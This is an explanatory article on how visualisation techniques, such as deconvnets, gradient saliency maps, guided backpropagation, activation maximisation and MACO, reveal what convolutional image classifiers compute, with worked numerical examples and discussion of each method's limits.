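# How visualisation shows what convolutional networks compute and how they classify images

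## What does a convolutional network compute, and what can be made visible?

A convolutional neural network is a type of neural network used mainly to recognise images. It takes in a grid of pixels, passes it through a series of layers, and returns one number for each category it can assign, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most of the layers consist of filters, which are small arrays of numbers. Engineers choose how many filters there are and how large they are, but a training procedure sets the numbers inside them. It adjusts these numbers using a large set of labelled photographs until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

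A trained network comes without a description of its parts. In their survey *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) trace several practical weaknesses of these networks to this gap, since nobody can predict what values the filters will take or interpret them directly. One response is visualisation, which turns the weights, activations and gradients inside a network into pictures. Some pictures show which patterns make a given part of the network respond, and others mark the regions of a photograph on which a classification was based. Researchers disagree about how closely either kind of picture matches what the network computes.

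Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 already had the two basic kinds of layer found in convolutional networks, and by 1996 American banks were reading cheques with a convolutional network from Yann LeCun's group. Success with photographs of everyday objects came only in 2012. Since about 2020 convolutional networks have competed with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and can combine information from any two patches at every layer. As of 2026, convolutional networks have been displaced by transformers in some uses, but they remain a standard choice in much of image processing.

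### Filters and feature maps

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer places a filter over a small patch of the image, multiplies each of the filter's weights by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter by one position and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the whole image, a process called convolution.

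For example, a 3×3 filter whose rows are each (−1, 0, 1), applied to a single channel with a bias of zero, detects changes from dark to bright, going from left to right. On a patch whose columns hold 0, 0 and 1, which is dark except for a bright right-hand edge, each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows together give 3. On a flat patch, where every pixel has the same value v, each row gives −v + 0 + v = 0, so the filter ignores overall brightness. On the mirror image of the first patch, with columns 1, 0 and 0, it gives −3.

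Most convolutional layers then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The −3 becomes 0, so the filter now marks edges of one polarity only. Without a nonlinear step like this, two convolutional layers in a row would be equivalent to a single convolution with a larger filter, and stacking layers would gain nothing.

The grid of values that one filter produces across all positions is a feature map. A layer has many filters, so its output has many channels, one feature map to each. "Unit", for a convolutional layer, means one such channel, and an activation is the value at one position in it. (Usage varies: in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that later sections draw on heavily, "neuron" means a single position in a channel.)

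*Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, uses as its example a small network that distinguishes photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The first layer has 32 filters of 3×3 and turns an image of 180×180 pixels into 32 feature maps of 178×178. The maps are one pixel smaller on each side because the filter must stay within the image. A pooling layer then shrinks the maps. Max-pooling with a 2×2 window and a stride of 2 (the step between one window and the next) keeps the largest of every four values, reducing 178×178 to 89×89. This gives later layers less to process but loses some precision about position, since a high value now indicates that the pattern occurred somewhere in a block of four positions, but not in which one.

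### From feature maps to a label

At the end of the network the grids have to become a verdict. Older designs use fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before; in such a layer a unit is one neuron. Many newer designs first average each feature map down to a single number and have only one fully connected layer after that. In either case the last layer gives each class a class score, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of class i is

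pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the score of class i and the sum runs over all the classes.

A class's probability can change even when its score does not. If the scores for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the score for dog then falls to 0 and the other two stay the same, the probability of cat rises to about 0.79. Anyone visualising the evidence for "cat" therefore has to choose whether to explain the score or the probability. Most of the methods in later sections use the score.

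Many of those methods also need the gradient, which is the list of rates at which a number changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. For the filter worked above, the rates are the weights. Brightening a pixel in the right-hand column by a small amount raises the output by the same amount, brightening one on the left lowers it, and brightening one in the middle has no effect. If a ReLU has set a negative output to zero, every rate through that output is also zero. Backpropagation combines these rates layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

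Training uses backpropagation to find how the network's error depends on each weight, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. For visualisation, researchers keep the weights fixed and continue backpropagation to the pixels. This gives a rate for every pixel, for example the rate at which the score for "cat" would change if that pixel grew brighter.

### ImageNet and four networks

Most experiments in this field use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The annual challenge described in that paper used a subset with 1000 classes and about 1.3 million training images, and "ImageNet" in a paper on visualisation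 nearly always means this subset. Some of its classes, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, are hard even for people to tell apart. Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several things.

The challenge ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, and gives a figure of about 5% for a trained human. Four networks from those years appear often in the literature.

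Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues introduced AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The network has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 60 million parameters. It won that year's ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 15.3%.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) presented the VGG networks, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. These are plain stacks of mostly 3×3 filters. The versions in common use, VGG-16 and VGG-19, have 16 and 19 weight layers.

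*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that won the 2014 ImageNet challenge. Each of its nine Inception modules sends the same input through four parallel branches (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions, and pooling) and joins their channels into one output. In the module that later papers call mixed4a, the branches produce 192, 208, 48 and 64 channels, for a total of 512.

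He, Zhang and colleagues introduced ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its distinguishing feature is the skip connection, which adds the input x of a block of layers to the block's output F(x), so that the network passes on F(x) + x. With this change they could train networks of up to 152 layers, and an ensemble of them won the 2015 ImageNet classification competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

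Classification challenge results don't reliably show how accurate the single networks that people visualise are, because entrants usually averaged the outputs of several networks. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) lists the top-1 error, which is how often a network's first guess is wrong, for single architectures: 41.8% for AlexNet, 34.2% for GoogLeNet, 28.5% for VGG-16 and 23.4% for ResNet-101. VGG-16's error is 5.7 percentage points lower than GoogLeNet's, although GoogLeNet's team beat the VGG team in the classification challenge.

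### How much of the image one activation covers

The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer, it is the same size as the filter. It grows in deeper layers, where its size can be calculated.

In a stack of two layers of 3×3 filters, an activation in the second layer depends on 3×3 neighbouring positions in the first layer's output, and each of those depends on 3×3 pixels. Along one side, three neighbouring windows of width 3 span 5 pixels, so the receptive field is 5×5. A third layer makes it 7×7. Simonyan and Zisserman built VGG on the observation that three such layers cover as much of the image as a single layer of 7×7 filters, with 27C² weights instead of 49C² (for C channels in and out) and three ReLUs instead of one.

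Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster. If a 2×2 pooling layer with stride 2 sits between the two convolutional layers, the second layer's filter spans three pooled positions, which come from six positions in the first layer's output. Six neighbouring windows of width 3 span 8 pixels, so the receptive field is 8×8. In general, a layer widens the field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in its input. Every pooling layer of stride 2 doubles that distance.

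The network that classifies cats and dogs in *Deep Learning with Python* alternates 3×3 convolutions with this kind of pooling. The chapter gives the sizes of its feature maps, and the last column is calculated using the rule above.

| Convolutional layer | Feature maps | Weights in one filter | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 of 178×178 | 27 | 3×3 |
| 2 | 64 of 87×87 | 288 | 8×8 |
| 3 | 128 of 41×41 | 576 | 18×18 |
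| 4 | 256 of 18×18 | 1,152 | 38×38 |
| 5 | 512 of 7×7 | 2,304 | 78×78 |

Units that respond to edges are in the early layers of a network and units that respond to whole objects are in the later ones, partly because early units have small receptive fields. A window of 3×3 pixels, for example, is too small to show a face. A unit's receptive field includes every pixel that can affect its activation, but some of those pixels may have almost no effect if the weights between them and the unit are small.

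### What can go straight onto a screen

First-layer filters are easy to visualise because each has exactly three channels of weights, which correspond to the red, green and blue of the image. Rescaling the weights to the range of pixel brightness turns the filter into a small colour picture of the pattern it responds to most strongly, among patches of equal overall contrast. GoogLeNet's first layer yields 64 such pictures, each 7×7 pixels. The hand-worked filter above would appear as a dark bar, a grey bar and a bright bar, which resembles the edge it detects.

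This method doesn't work for the second layer. A second-layer filter in the cat-and-dog network has 32 channels of weights, one for each feature map of the first layer, and none of these maps is a colour. One could print the filter as 32 grey tiles of 3×3, but a bright spot on the seventh tile would mean only that the filter gives a large positive weight to the output of unit 7 at that position. To interpret the spot, one must already know what unit 7 responds to. A fifth-layer filter has 256 tiles, and each corresponds to a unit that is itself separated from the pixels by several layers of such weighting.

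Feature maps, by contrast, are easy to display at any depth, since each is a two-dimensional grid. When Deep Learning with Python plots the sixth channel of the first layer for a picture of a cat, the cat's diagonal edges light up. Retraining the network might put a different filter in that channel. Another limit is that one photograph produces 992 maps across the five convolutional layers, and those in the last layer are only 7×7. More seriously, a feature map shows only where a unit was active on this cat, not what else would have activated the unit or whether its activity affected the answer "cat".

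### Explaining a unit and explaining a decision

Those two gaps correspond to two questions. The first is what a part of the network responds to in general, and a good answer has to hold across images. The second is why a particular image received its label, and the answer may hold for that image alone. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* illustrates the second question with a classifier that labels a truck as a fridge, so that somebody has to find out why. *Feature Visualization* makes the same distinction between feature visualisation, which generates images to show what a part of a network responds to, and attribution, which studies which part of a given image was responsible for a given activation.

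Gradients with respect to an image's pixels can be used to visualise either a unit in the network or the network's response to a particular photograph. To visualise a unit, we start from random noise, then repeatedly compute the gradient of the unit's activation and change the pixels slightly along it. The resulting image shows a pattern that strongly activates the unit. For a photograph, we compute the gradient of one class score once and display its size at each pixel. The resulting heatmap shows how sensitive that score is to small changes in each pixel of that photograph.

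Knowing what a unit responds to does not tell us whether it affected the classification of a particular image. A unit that responds to wheels may have had no part in labelling a photograph "truck", because the wheels may be out of frame or the unit may have little influence on the score for trucks. Conversely, a heatmap that is bright over a wheel marks a location but does not show which feature the network used there. The heatmap would look much the same whether the network used the round outline, the texture of the rubber or the shadow under the vehicle.

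The field's terms do not always distinguish images that excite one chosen unit from reconstructions of one chosen photograph from a layer's activations, though the two should be interpreted differently. Grün and colleagues call all visualisation methods "feature visualization" and sort them by how they operate: some modify the input and measure what changes, some work backwards through the layers, and some reconstruct an input. This grouping is useful to a programmer, but it puts both kinds of image in the last group.

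In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge added a task in which an entry had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, they wanted to test whether algorithms had learned the appearance of the object itself rather than its surroundings. A correct label alone doesn't show this. If most photographs of some kind of fish show it in an angler's hands, a network can score well on that class by detecting fingers, and readers can't tell this from its class score.

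## How is an activation traced back to the pixels that caused it?

Suppose a unit in the fifth layer of a network is strongly active on a photograph. Its feature map gives a rough location, but at that depth the receptive field may cover most of the photograph, and much of that area may be unrelated to the activation. To narrow down the cause, researchers compare many images that activate the unit, or send a signal from the activation back through the layers to the pixels.

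### The patches that activate a unit most

The simplest method needs only the network's ordinary forward pass. Researchers run a large set of images through the network, sort them by how strongly a given unit responded, and look at the highest-ranked ones. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, did this with about 10 million image regions that a separate algorithm had picked out as likely to contain an object. They removed regions that largely repeated a higher-scoring one and displayed the top 16 for each unit. They did not average these regions because an average would hide the different kinds of pattern that one unit can respond to.

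Their network was a version of AlexNet, and the units came from the pooled output of its fifth convolutional layer. Some rows of patches had an obvious theme, such as people, text or red blobs. Another row mixed dog faces with arrays of dots. A dog's eyes and nose are dark spots on a lighter background, so this unit may respond to spots in both cases. It may also respond to two unrelated things, and the patches fit both explanations.

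The size of the patches adds to the ambiguity. A unit in this layer has a receptive field of 195×195 pixels in a 227×227 input, so each patch shows most of the picture. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) narrows the area by marking the region in each of a unit's top five images where its activation exceeds a threshold. Like a heatmap, the marking shows where the unit responded but not which feature it responded to.

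A row of similar patches is also weak evidence that the unit itself is special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ranked images by a randomly weighted sum of all the units in a layer instead of by one unit's activation. Judging by eye, they found that the top images again looked alike, both for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) later measured this likeness as the average similarity between pairs of top images, which can be calculated for both single units and weighted sums.

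### The deconvolutional network

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which structures inside a patch had produced the activation. Their tool was the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which uses the components of a convolutional network in reverse order to get from feature maps to pixels. Zeiler and other colleagues had proposed deconvnets in 2011 as a way of learning features without labels. Here the deconvnet learns nothing and reuses the filters of the trained network. The procedure is as follows:

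1. Run an image through the network. In every max-pooling window, record which position held the largest value. These records are called switches.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the position that the switch recorded, and put zeros in the rest of the window.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: apply the transposed version of the layer's filters, which gives a reconstruction of the layer beneath.
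6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

The deconvnet needs the switches because max-pooling discards positions. If a window held the values 1, 7, 3 and 2, the network passed on only the 7. When a signal of 5 comes back to this window, the deconvnet uses the switch to put the 5 where the 7 stood and sets the other three positions to 0. It also rectifies the signal, because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU and Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructions to be non-negative too.

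A filter combines the values of a patch into one number, and its transpose spreads one number over a patch in proportion to the filter's weights. For example, if the edge filter from the previous section, whose rows are each (−1, 0, 1), has an activation of 3, the transpose puts (−3, 0, 3) in every row of the patch. If grey stands for zero, this appears as a dark bar to the left of a bright one. Where patches overlap, the transpose adds their values.

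The projection differs from the patch that produced this activation, which had columns of 0, 0 and 1. For a first-layer unit, the projection is always the filter itself, with more or less contrast. In deeper layers, the switches differ from image to image, and the projection resembles a fragment of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that the method shows only one activation at a time, not the joint activity of a layer.

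### Three ways back through a ReLU

Shortly afterwards, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, traced class scores to pixels using ordinary backpropagation. They started from a classifier that simply multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a classifier, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A convolutional network is not linear, but near a given image I₀ a linear function approximates its score for class c:

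S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

A single backward pass gives w, which has three values for each pixel, one per colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues set the heatmap's brightness at each pixel to the largest of the three, ignoring signs. A bright spot therefore doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

They used these maps to enter the box-drawing task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, and a segmentation algorithm used the colours of both to find the object's outline. Their top-5 error was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but unlike their network, it was trained on location labels. The maps evidently carry some information about location, though the segmentation algorithm also contributed to the result.

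Simonyan and colleagues also compared their method with the deconvnet layer by layer. Backpropagation and the deconvnet apply the same transposed filter at a convolution, and at max-pooling both send the signal to the position recorded by the switch. (The deconvnet skips the contrast normalisation layers found in AlexNet-style networks.) The one important difference is at the ReLU, where backpropagation passes the signal wherever the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes it wherever the returning signal itself is positive, regardless of the forward input.

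In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which passes a signal only if both the signal and the forward input are positive. The table shows what each method does at three positions of a ReLU layer.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Returning signal | −4 | 5 | 6 |
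| Passed on by the gradient | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Passed on by the deconvnet | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 6 |

At position 1, the ReLU was active, and the −4 means that a larger value there would have lowered the activation under study. The gradient keeps the −4, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation discard it. At position 2, the ReLU's output was zero, so a small change in its input would have had no effect, but the deconvnet still passes on the 5.

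Only the gradient is a true derivative, and the alternatives are justified largely by how their pictures look. In a footnote to the version of their paper published in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus mention that they also tried the gradient's rule at the ReLU and got much less clear pictures.

The network Springenberg and colleagues studied had no max-pooling layers, only convolutions, some with a stride of 2, so there were no switches to record. Without switches or an input image, the deconvnet produced usable pictures for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for higher ones. Their explanation is that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, whereas a higher unit responds to many different-looking inputs, which no single picture can represent. The method therefore needs information about the specific image being explained. Guided backpropagation gets this information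 from the record of which ReLUs were active.

To compare the three methods, they replaced the strides in the trained network with max-pooling, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, and its pictures of the highest layers were much sharper than those from the other two methods. Adding pooling only after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet. Grün and colleagues also found it the sharpest of the three on VGG-16.

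The method produces this sharpness partly by leaving a lot out. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, explains that a pixel stands out only if a chain of active units links it to the output and every derivative along the chain is positive. Many more pixels are therefore exactly zero than in a gradient map. The resulting image also omits evidence against the output, even if the network relied on it.

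Sharpness is also a poor guide to whether a visualisation is faithful to the network. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concludes that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly redraw the input image. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still counts high resolution as the main strength of both methods, but notes that both, like the gradient, can assign zero importance to an input that changes the prediction.

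### What the projections showed

Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to a network closely modelled on AlexNet. They randomly selected feature maps in each layer and found each map's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation images. They projected each activation separately back to pixels and showed the result beside the image patch it came from.

Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 units were more specific to particular classes, responding to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 units responded to whole objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. The authors based these descriptions on their reading of the pictures and did not report how many units fit them.

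The nine patches for one unit in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, because the objects in the foreground were different. The projections showed the grass behind those objects, suggesting that the unit responded to grass. Someone who had only the patches might have called the unit uninterpretable or named it after the most common object.

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much these pictures depend on the unit being traced. They ran AlexNet on a photograph and kept everything the backward pass takes from the forward pass, such as the switches, changing only where the backward pass started. They started from the most active unit, then from a random one, then from a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely changed, particularly for the deeper layers, whether they used the deconvnet, the gradient or a method very similar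 to guided backpropagation. A projection may therefore seem to fit a unit mainly because the researcher picked an image that activates it strongly.

This result does not refute the finding about the grass unit. If the photograph alone had determined the projections, they would probably also show the foreground objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi also got less sharp pictures from the deconvnet than Zeiler and Fergus, possibly because they could not obtain the modified AlexNet and used a standard one. A more direct check is to cover the region that a projection highlights. When Zeiler and Fergus did this for a few other units, activity fell sharply, but for the grass unit they report only the projections.

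Zeiler and Fergus also followed units through training, projecting each unit's strongest activation back to pixels at eight points from the 1st epoch to the 64th (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper ones took shape only after 40 to 50 epochs. They concluded that a network needs to train until it has fully converged. Some projections changed abruptly between points because a different image had come to activate the unit most strongly.

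### Redesigning AlexNet from the pictures

The most practical result came from examining AlexNet, whose first layer has filters of 11×11 pixels and a stride of 4. Zeiler and Fergus saw that these filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The projections from the second layer contained aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart. For example, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, sampled every 4 pixels, look like stripes that repeat every 20.

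Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the artefacts in the second layer disappeared. In single-network tests, the top-5 validation error fell from 18.1% for their own copy of the original AlexNet to 16.5% for the redesigned network, and the top-1 error fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the first layer, because Zeiler and Fergus report no run that changes only that layer's filter size and stride. Their redesigned network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had partial ones because its makers had split it across two graphics processors.

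Even if the first layer accounted for the whole gain, this would not prove that the projections are faithful. Halving the stride gives each feature map about four times as many positions, and the extra detail available to later layers could reduce the error whatever the projections showed. The deconvnet was needed only to reveal the aliasing in the second layer, because the gap in the first layer's coverage was already visible in the filter weights, which can be displayed directly.

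## Which image excites a unit most, and does it describe the unit?

The deconvnet and its relatives start from a photograph, so their pictures depend partly on which photograph the researcher chose. Activation maximisation needs no photograph, because it adjusts pixel values to search for the image that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly. The resulting image, called a feature visualisation, shows only where the unit's response peaks, and a network in ordinary use rarely receives anything like it. Researchers therefore make a large inference when they treat it as a description of what the unit detects, as they often do.

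### The linear case

For a first-layer filter, the best image follows from a formula. Leaving out the bias and the ReLU, the activation of a filter with weights w on a patch x is the weighted sum w · x. Doubling every pixel value doubles the activation, so the question only makes sense for patches of equal overall strength. The usual measure of strength is the norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. For patches of norm ρ,

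w · x = ‖w‖ ρ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and x if we treat both as arrows in a space with one axis per pixel. The activation is largest when θ is zero, so the best patch is the filter itself, scaled to norm ρ.

The edge filter from the first section, whose rows are each (−1, 0, 1), has norm √6. A patch identical to the filter also has norm √6 and gives an activation of 6. The patch with columns 0, 0 and 1 gave 3, and scaling it up to the same norm raises its activation only to about 4.2, because it lacks the dark left-hand column that would also increase the activation.

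In deeper layers the activation is no longer a linear function of the pixels, and no such formula exists. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, kept the question and changed the way of answering it. For a unit with activation a(x), they looked for the image of norm ρ with the largest a(x), using gradient ascent:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
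2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Change every pixel by a small step along the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to norm ρ, the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Their networks were small and not convolutional, and were trained on 28×28-pixel handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural scenes. Gradient ascent can stop at a local peak, so they ran it from nine random starts per unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network and found that it mostly activated that unit rather than the others. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that backward projections are much less specific to a unit when they projected from different units using the same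 photograph.

### Choosing what to maximise

Most later work drops the fixed norm and subtracts a penalty instead:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)].

Here R(x) is a number that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph, and λ sets its weight relative to the activation. If a(x) is linear and R(x) is ‖x‖², the solution is w/(2λ), which is again the filter, up to scale.

The term a(x) can be the activation at one position of a channel or the sum over all its positions. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses the sum. A pattern that excites the channel increases this sum wherever it appears, so the images tend to repeat the pattern across the frame.

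For a class, a(x) can be the class score or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to class scores in 2013, and *Feature Visualization* reports that scores give better images than probabilities do. The standard explanation is that an optimiser can raise the probability of "cat" simply by removing anything that resembles a dog. *Feature Visualization* adds that optimising through the softmax may just be harder.

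Optimisation can also target a whole layer. DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka introduced on Google's research blog in 2015, maximises the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) accordingly treats it as activation maximisation extended from single units to layers. Because the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, the most active units change the image most. If a cloud in a photograph weakly activates units that respond to dogs, each step makes the cloud more dog-like, which activates those units further. A DeepDream picture therefore shows what a layer amplifies in a particular starting image, not what excites any single unit most.

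### Why the optimiser produces noise

When gradient ascent is run on a deep convolutional network without a penalty, it produces fine-grained speckle that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. According to *Feature Visualization*, some of what the unit detects appears if the optimisation runs long enough, but the speckle still dominates.

One reason is that an image contains so many values. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose a unit were linear, with weights of average size 0.1. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign would raise the activation by about 150, yet a person would hardly see the change. Adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a network misclassifies them, rely on the same sensitivity.

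This explains why the optimiser can succeed without drawing an object, but not why the result is so fine-grained. *Feature Visualization* attributes much of the fine pattern to strides and pooling, while acknowledging that nobody fully understands it. For example, a filter of width 3 that moves 2 pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on along one side of the image, so every second pixel belongs to two windows and the pixels between belong to one. The pixels in two windows receive more of the gradient during backpropagation. In two dimensions this makes a checkerboard, which builds up in the image over thousands of gradient steps.

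The problem is milder close to the input. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied plain activation maximisation to early convolutional layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images, and obtained clear pictures like those from early layers of classifiers. It attributes their clarity to the short path back to the pixels.

### Blur, jitter and Fourier space

The first remedies suppressed fine detail directly. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi applied a penalty called total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Other researchers blurred the image slightly after every step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such regularisers to make the images more recognisable than earlier ones. These methods weaken edges along with the noise, because edges are also abrupt differences between neighbouring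 pixels.

Jitter, which came from DeepDream, shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. A checkerboard that activates a unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's strides loses its effect after a one-pixel shift, but a dog's face does not. Random rotation and rescaling work the same way.

*Feature Visualization* combined these transformations with an optimiser that adjusts waves instead of individual pixels. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones a few pixels wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. The optimiser adjusts a set of wave coefficients z, and the method multiplies each by a weight that is large for broad waves and small for fine ones, then converts the result to pixels.

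Plain gradient ascent applies the weight twice, when the gradient passes back to z and when the new z becomes an image. A ripple with a tenth of the weight of a broad wave grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. The article used Adam, an optimiser that evens out step sizes, which would reduce the factor to roughly ten. Unlike blurring, the weighting leaves the best possible image unchanged and alters only the route towards it, so a fine pattern can still form if the gradient consistently points towards it. The article leaves open whether the weighting merely speeds up the search or also steers it to different peaks, because the optimisation was still improving when it was stopped.

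The published recipe runs for 2,560 steps. At each step it pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops it. With so many settings, the resulting images may reflect the settings rather than the unit. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* provides some evidence against this for class units of Inception-V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet. It varied the strength of the regularisation and found the images broadly stable and easy to match to their classes, but the researchers who judged this knew which class to expect.

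### Letting a generator draw the image

A stronger constraint is to allow only images that a second network can produce. In 2016 Anh Nguyen, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues used an image generator G, trained beforehand to turn a short list of numbers c into a realistic image. They maximised the unit's activation, a(G(c)), by adjusting c instead of the pixels. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to c.

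These visualisations were the most realistic of their time, but *Feature Visualization* points out that it may be unclear which parts come from the classifier and which from the generator. If a unit responds to two dark spots above a dark bar, a generator trained on photographs may add the rest of a face, because that arrangement appeared in faces in its training data.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, avoided generators for this reason. They studied a network that predicts human brain activity, and optimised images for the brain region that responds most to faces. Eyes, noses and jaws appeared in all five runs. Without a generator, these features cannot have come from faces that the image-making process had already learned.

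### Fixing the magnitudes

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the 2017 method fails on newer networks no matter how many transformations are added. The images it produced for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do, while those for VGG showed no such excess.

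Their method, MACO, writes each wave coefficient as

z = r e^(iφ),

with magnitude r and phase φ. It sets every r to the average magnitude of that wave across ImageNet and lets the optimiser change only φ. The image can then never contain more fine detail overall than an average photograph, and the penalty term and its λ become unnecessary. Phase is the natural part to leave free because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The number of values to optimise also halves, and two transformations are enough, random cropping and a little added noise.

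Fel and colleagues compared 500 class visualisations from each method on three networks. On a ResNet, MACO's images were closer to photographs of the class in the network's intermediate layers, at a distance of 1248 against 1837 for the 2017 method. On a second measure of distance from photographs, the methods were nearly equal (313 against 318). The methods differed most when the researchers tested the images on other classifiers. VGG-16 recognised the intended class in 90% of the MACO images made for the ResNet, but in only 20% of those made with the 2017 method.

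MACO builds a property of photographs into its images, so a better score for resemblance to photographs partly results from the design. Whether other networks recognise the images is a more informative test, but someone who wants to know what is peculiar about one network may need the patterns that no other network recognises. Fel and colleagues concede that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and that showing a spurious cue may require images outside the natural range.

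The MACO paper's own ablation shows that making the images more realistic lowers the class score. On a vision transformer, MACO's images reached a score of about 5. Removing the cropping raised it to about 8, and removing the added noise as well raised it to almost 12, but the images looked less like photographs. The readable images therefore excite the unit much less than the strongest image would.

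*VITAL* (2025), which introduces a competing method, criticises MACO and the older recipe because their images fill the frame with repeated fragments. In its tests, a classifier not trained on ImageNet's labels named the correct class for 13% of one set of MACO images, compared with 69% for ImageNet photographs. The 13% is far below the rates Fel and colleagues reported. The two papers used different judges and image sizes, so the figures do not contradict each other, but they show how much such a score depends on the test. *VITAL* describes its own images as cleaner, but says its method also has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

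### Units with several kinds of preferred image

Erhan and colleagues found that, for each unit, optimisation from most random starts led to the same pattern. A single pattern would be misleading for the "grocery store" unit of an ImageNet network, since photographs in that class show shelves of fruit, cashiers at work or a shopfront seen from the car park. An unguided optimiser may put pieces of each scene in different corners of the image.

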